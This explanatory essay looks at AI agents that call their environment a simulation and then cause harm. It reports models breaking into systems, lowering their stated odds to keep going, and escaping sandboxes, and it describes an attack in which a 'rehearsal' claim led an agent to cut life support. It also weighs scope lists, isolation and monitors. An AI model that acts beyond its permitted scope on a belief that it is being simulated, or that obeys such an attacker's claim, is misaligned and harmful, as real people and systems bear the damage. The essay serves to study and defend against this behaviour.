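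Anthropic had similar trouble with its own replication, in which an automated auditor built impossible security exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This could mean that they would behave well in a real environment, or that they would first convince themselves it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

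An experiment with xAI's Grok models suggests that an agent's talk of a simulation doesn't always drive its behaviour. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. An attacker then sent messages claiming that the habitat was a rehearsal and that passing it required switching life support off. Before the messages arrived, Grok 4.7 had called its setting a simulation in 75% of episodes, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6. When the system prompt presented the messages as the agent's own assignment, Grok 4.7 cut life support in all six episodes. But Grok 4.6 had kept it off to the end in all ten comparable episodes, although it rarely mentioned a simulation. There were too few episodes to rule out an effect of such talk, but the experiment does show that an attacker can use the claim "this is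 only a rehearsal" as part of an attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right for violations of scope, since an instruction to leave other systems alone applies in a simulation too. The exact rates are much less reliable. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models instructed to attack something, so it may not carry over to an agent with a routine task such as paying invoices.

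### How confident an agent has to be

Suppose an action brings a benefit *b* if the environment is simulated and does harm *h* if it is real. An agent that gives the simulation a probability of *p* should act only if

*p* *b* > (1 − *p*) *h*,

which is the same as *p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*). If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or just over 99.9%.

For example, the invoice agent may be about to test a €4,000 transfer to an unverified account in what it believes is a test copy of the bank's system. The trial saves €4 worth of work if the agent is right and loses the €4,000 if it is wrong.

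| Confidence that the bank is simulated | Expected benefit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | €3.80 | €200 |
| 99% | €3.96 | €40 |
| 99.9% | €3.996 | €4 |
| 99.99% | €3.9996 | €0.40 |

When Anthropic's investigators paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less and added that its next step wasn't harmful in itself. That may have been true, but the step was part of a harmful plan. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the chance that the target is real would have to be below about 0.1% to justify proceeding, and even 1% is ten times that.

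An agent could plausibly start a test more than 99.9% confident that the systems it reaches are simulated. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If an agent used that rate as its initial probability that the systems were real, its confidence that they were simulated would be well above 99.9%. But a single observation about 24 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would bring its confidence below that level, and a security certificate that a simulation couldn't forge would easily be strong enough evidence. The rate also understates the chance that the systems are real, because it leaves out runs in which a model had a live connection and did no damage.

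An agent that wrongly assumes a bank is simulated can't make up for the mistake by acting many times, because every trial transfer is real. The agent's confidence may also come from the same biased reasoning it should guard against. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing actual work. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore far from enough evidence that it is in one.

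Ordinary software work can also lead an agent to treat a real action as a simulated one. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to empty the test version of the invoice database, but an old settings file contains the address of the live one. A good test copy has the same tables and similar entries, so the agent can't tell the two apart by inspecting their contents. Before deleting anything, the agent's software should compare the database's identifier with the one the operator has recorded for the test copy. This check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

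### Acting as if every effect is real

A designer could avoid these estimates by having the agent always treat its actions as real. The agent would then behave the same way in simulated and real settings, which would make test results easier to interpret. But it would also refuse harmless exercises. Security testers couldn't measure what a model can do if it declined to attack a fictional company, and a test bank would be of little use if the invoice agent needed a manager's approval for every trial transfer. A company that gave up 2,000 trials worth €4 each would lose €8,000, as much as it would lose from two wrong transfers of €4,000.

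Under a better version of the rule, the operator lists the systems that the agent may act on, and the agent leaves everything else alone, whether or not it looks real. The agent can then attack the fictional company without having to decide whether the rest of the internet is simulated. The list has to identify systems exactly, because a name alone would not have kept Opus 4.7 away from the real company.

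Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions. If a prompt says "You do not have internet access" but someone has left the connection open, the model may take the statement as evidence that whatever it reaches is simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the connection is open. Partners should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, since three of the four incidents began after the assigned target had become unreachable or the model had failed to find the text there. A working way to give up would also help, judging by the replays in which the research model abandoned its task when it could do so without penalty.

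None of these instructions is reliable enough to use alone. GPT-6 Astra completed 4 attacks in 49 runs with an explicit limit on scope, and Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder given three turns earlier. Isolation is still necessary because it prevents external effects whether or not the model treats its environment as real. AISI also says that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly. Anthropic recommends sandboxes without internet access by default, a configuration check before every evaluation, and a monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope.

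Isolation can also fail. The connection in Anthropic's exercises was open by mistake, but OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. If that happens again, the outcome will depend on whether the model stops when it reaches a system that isn't on its list.
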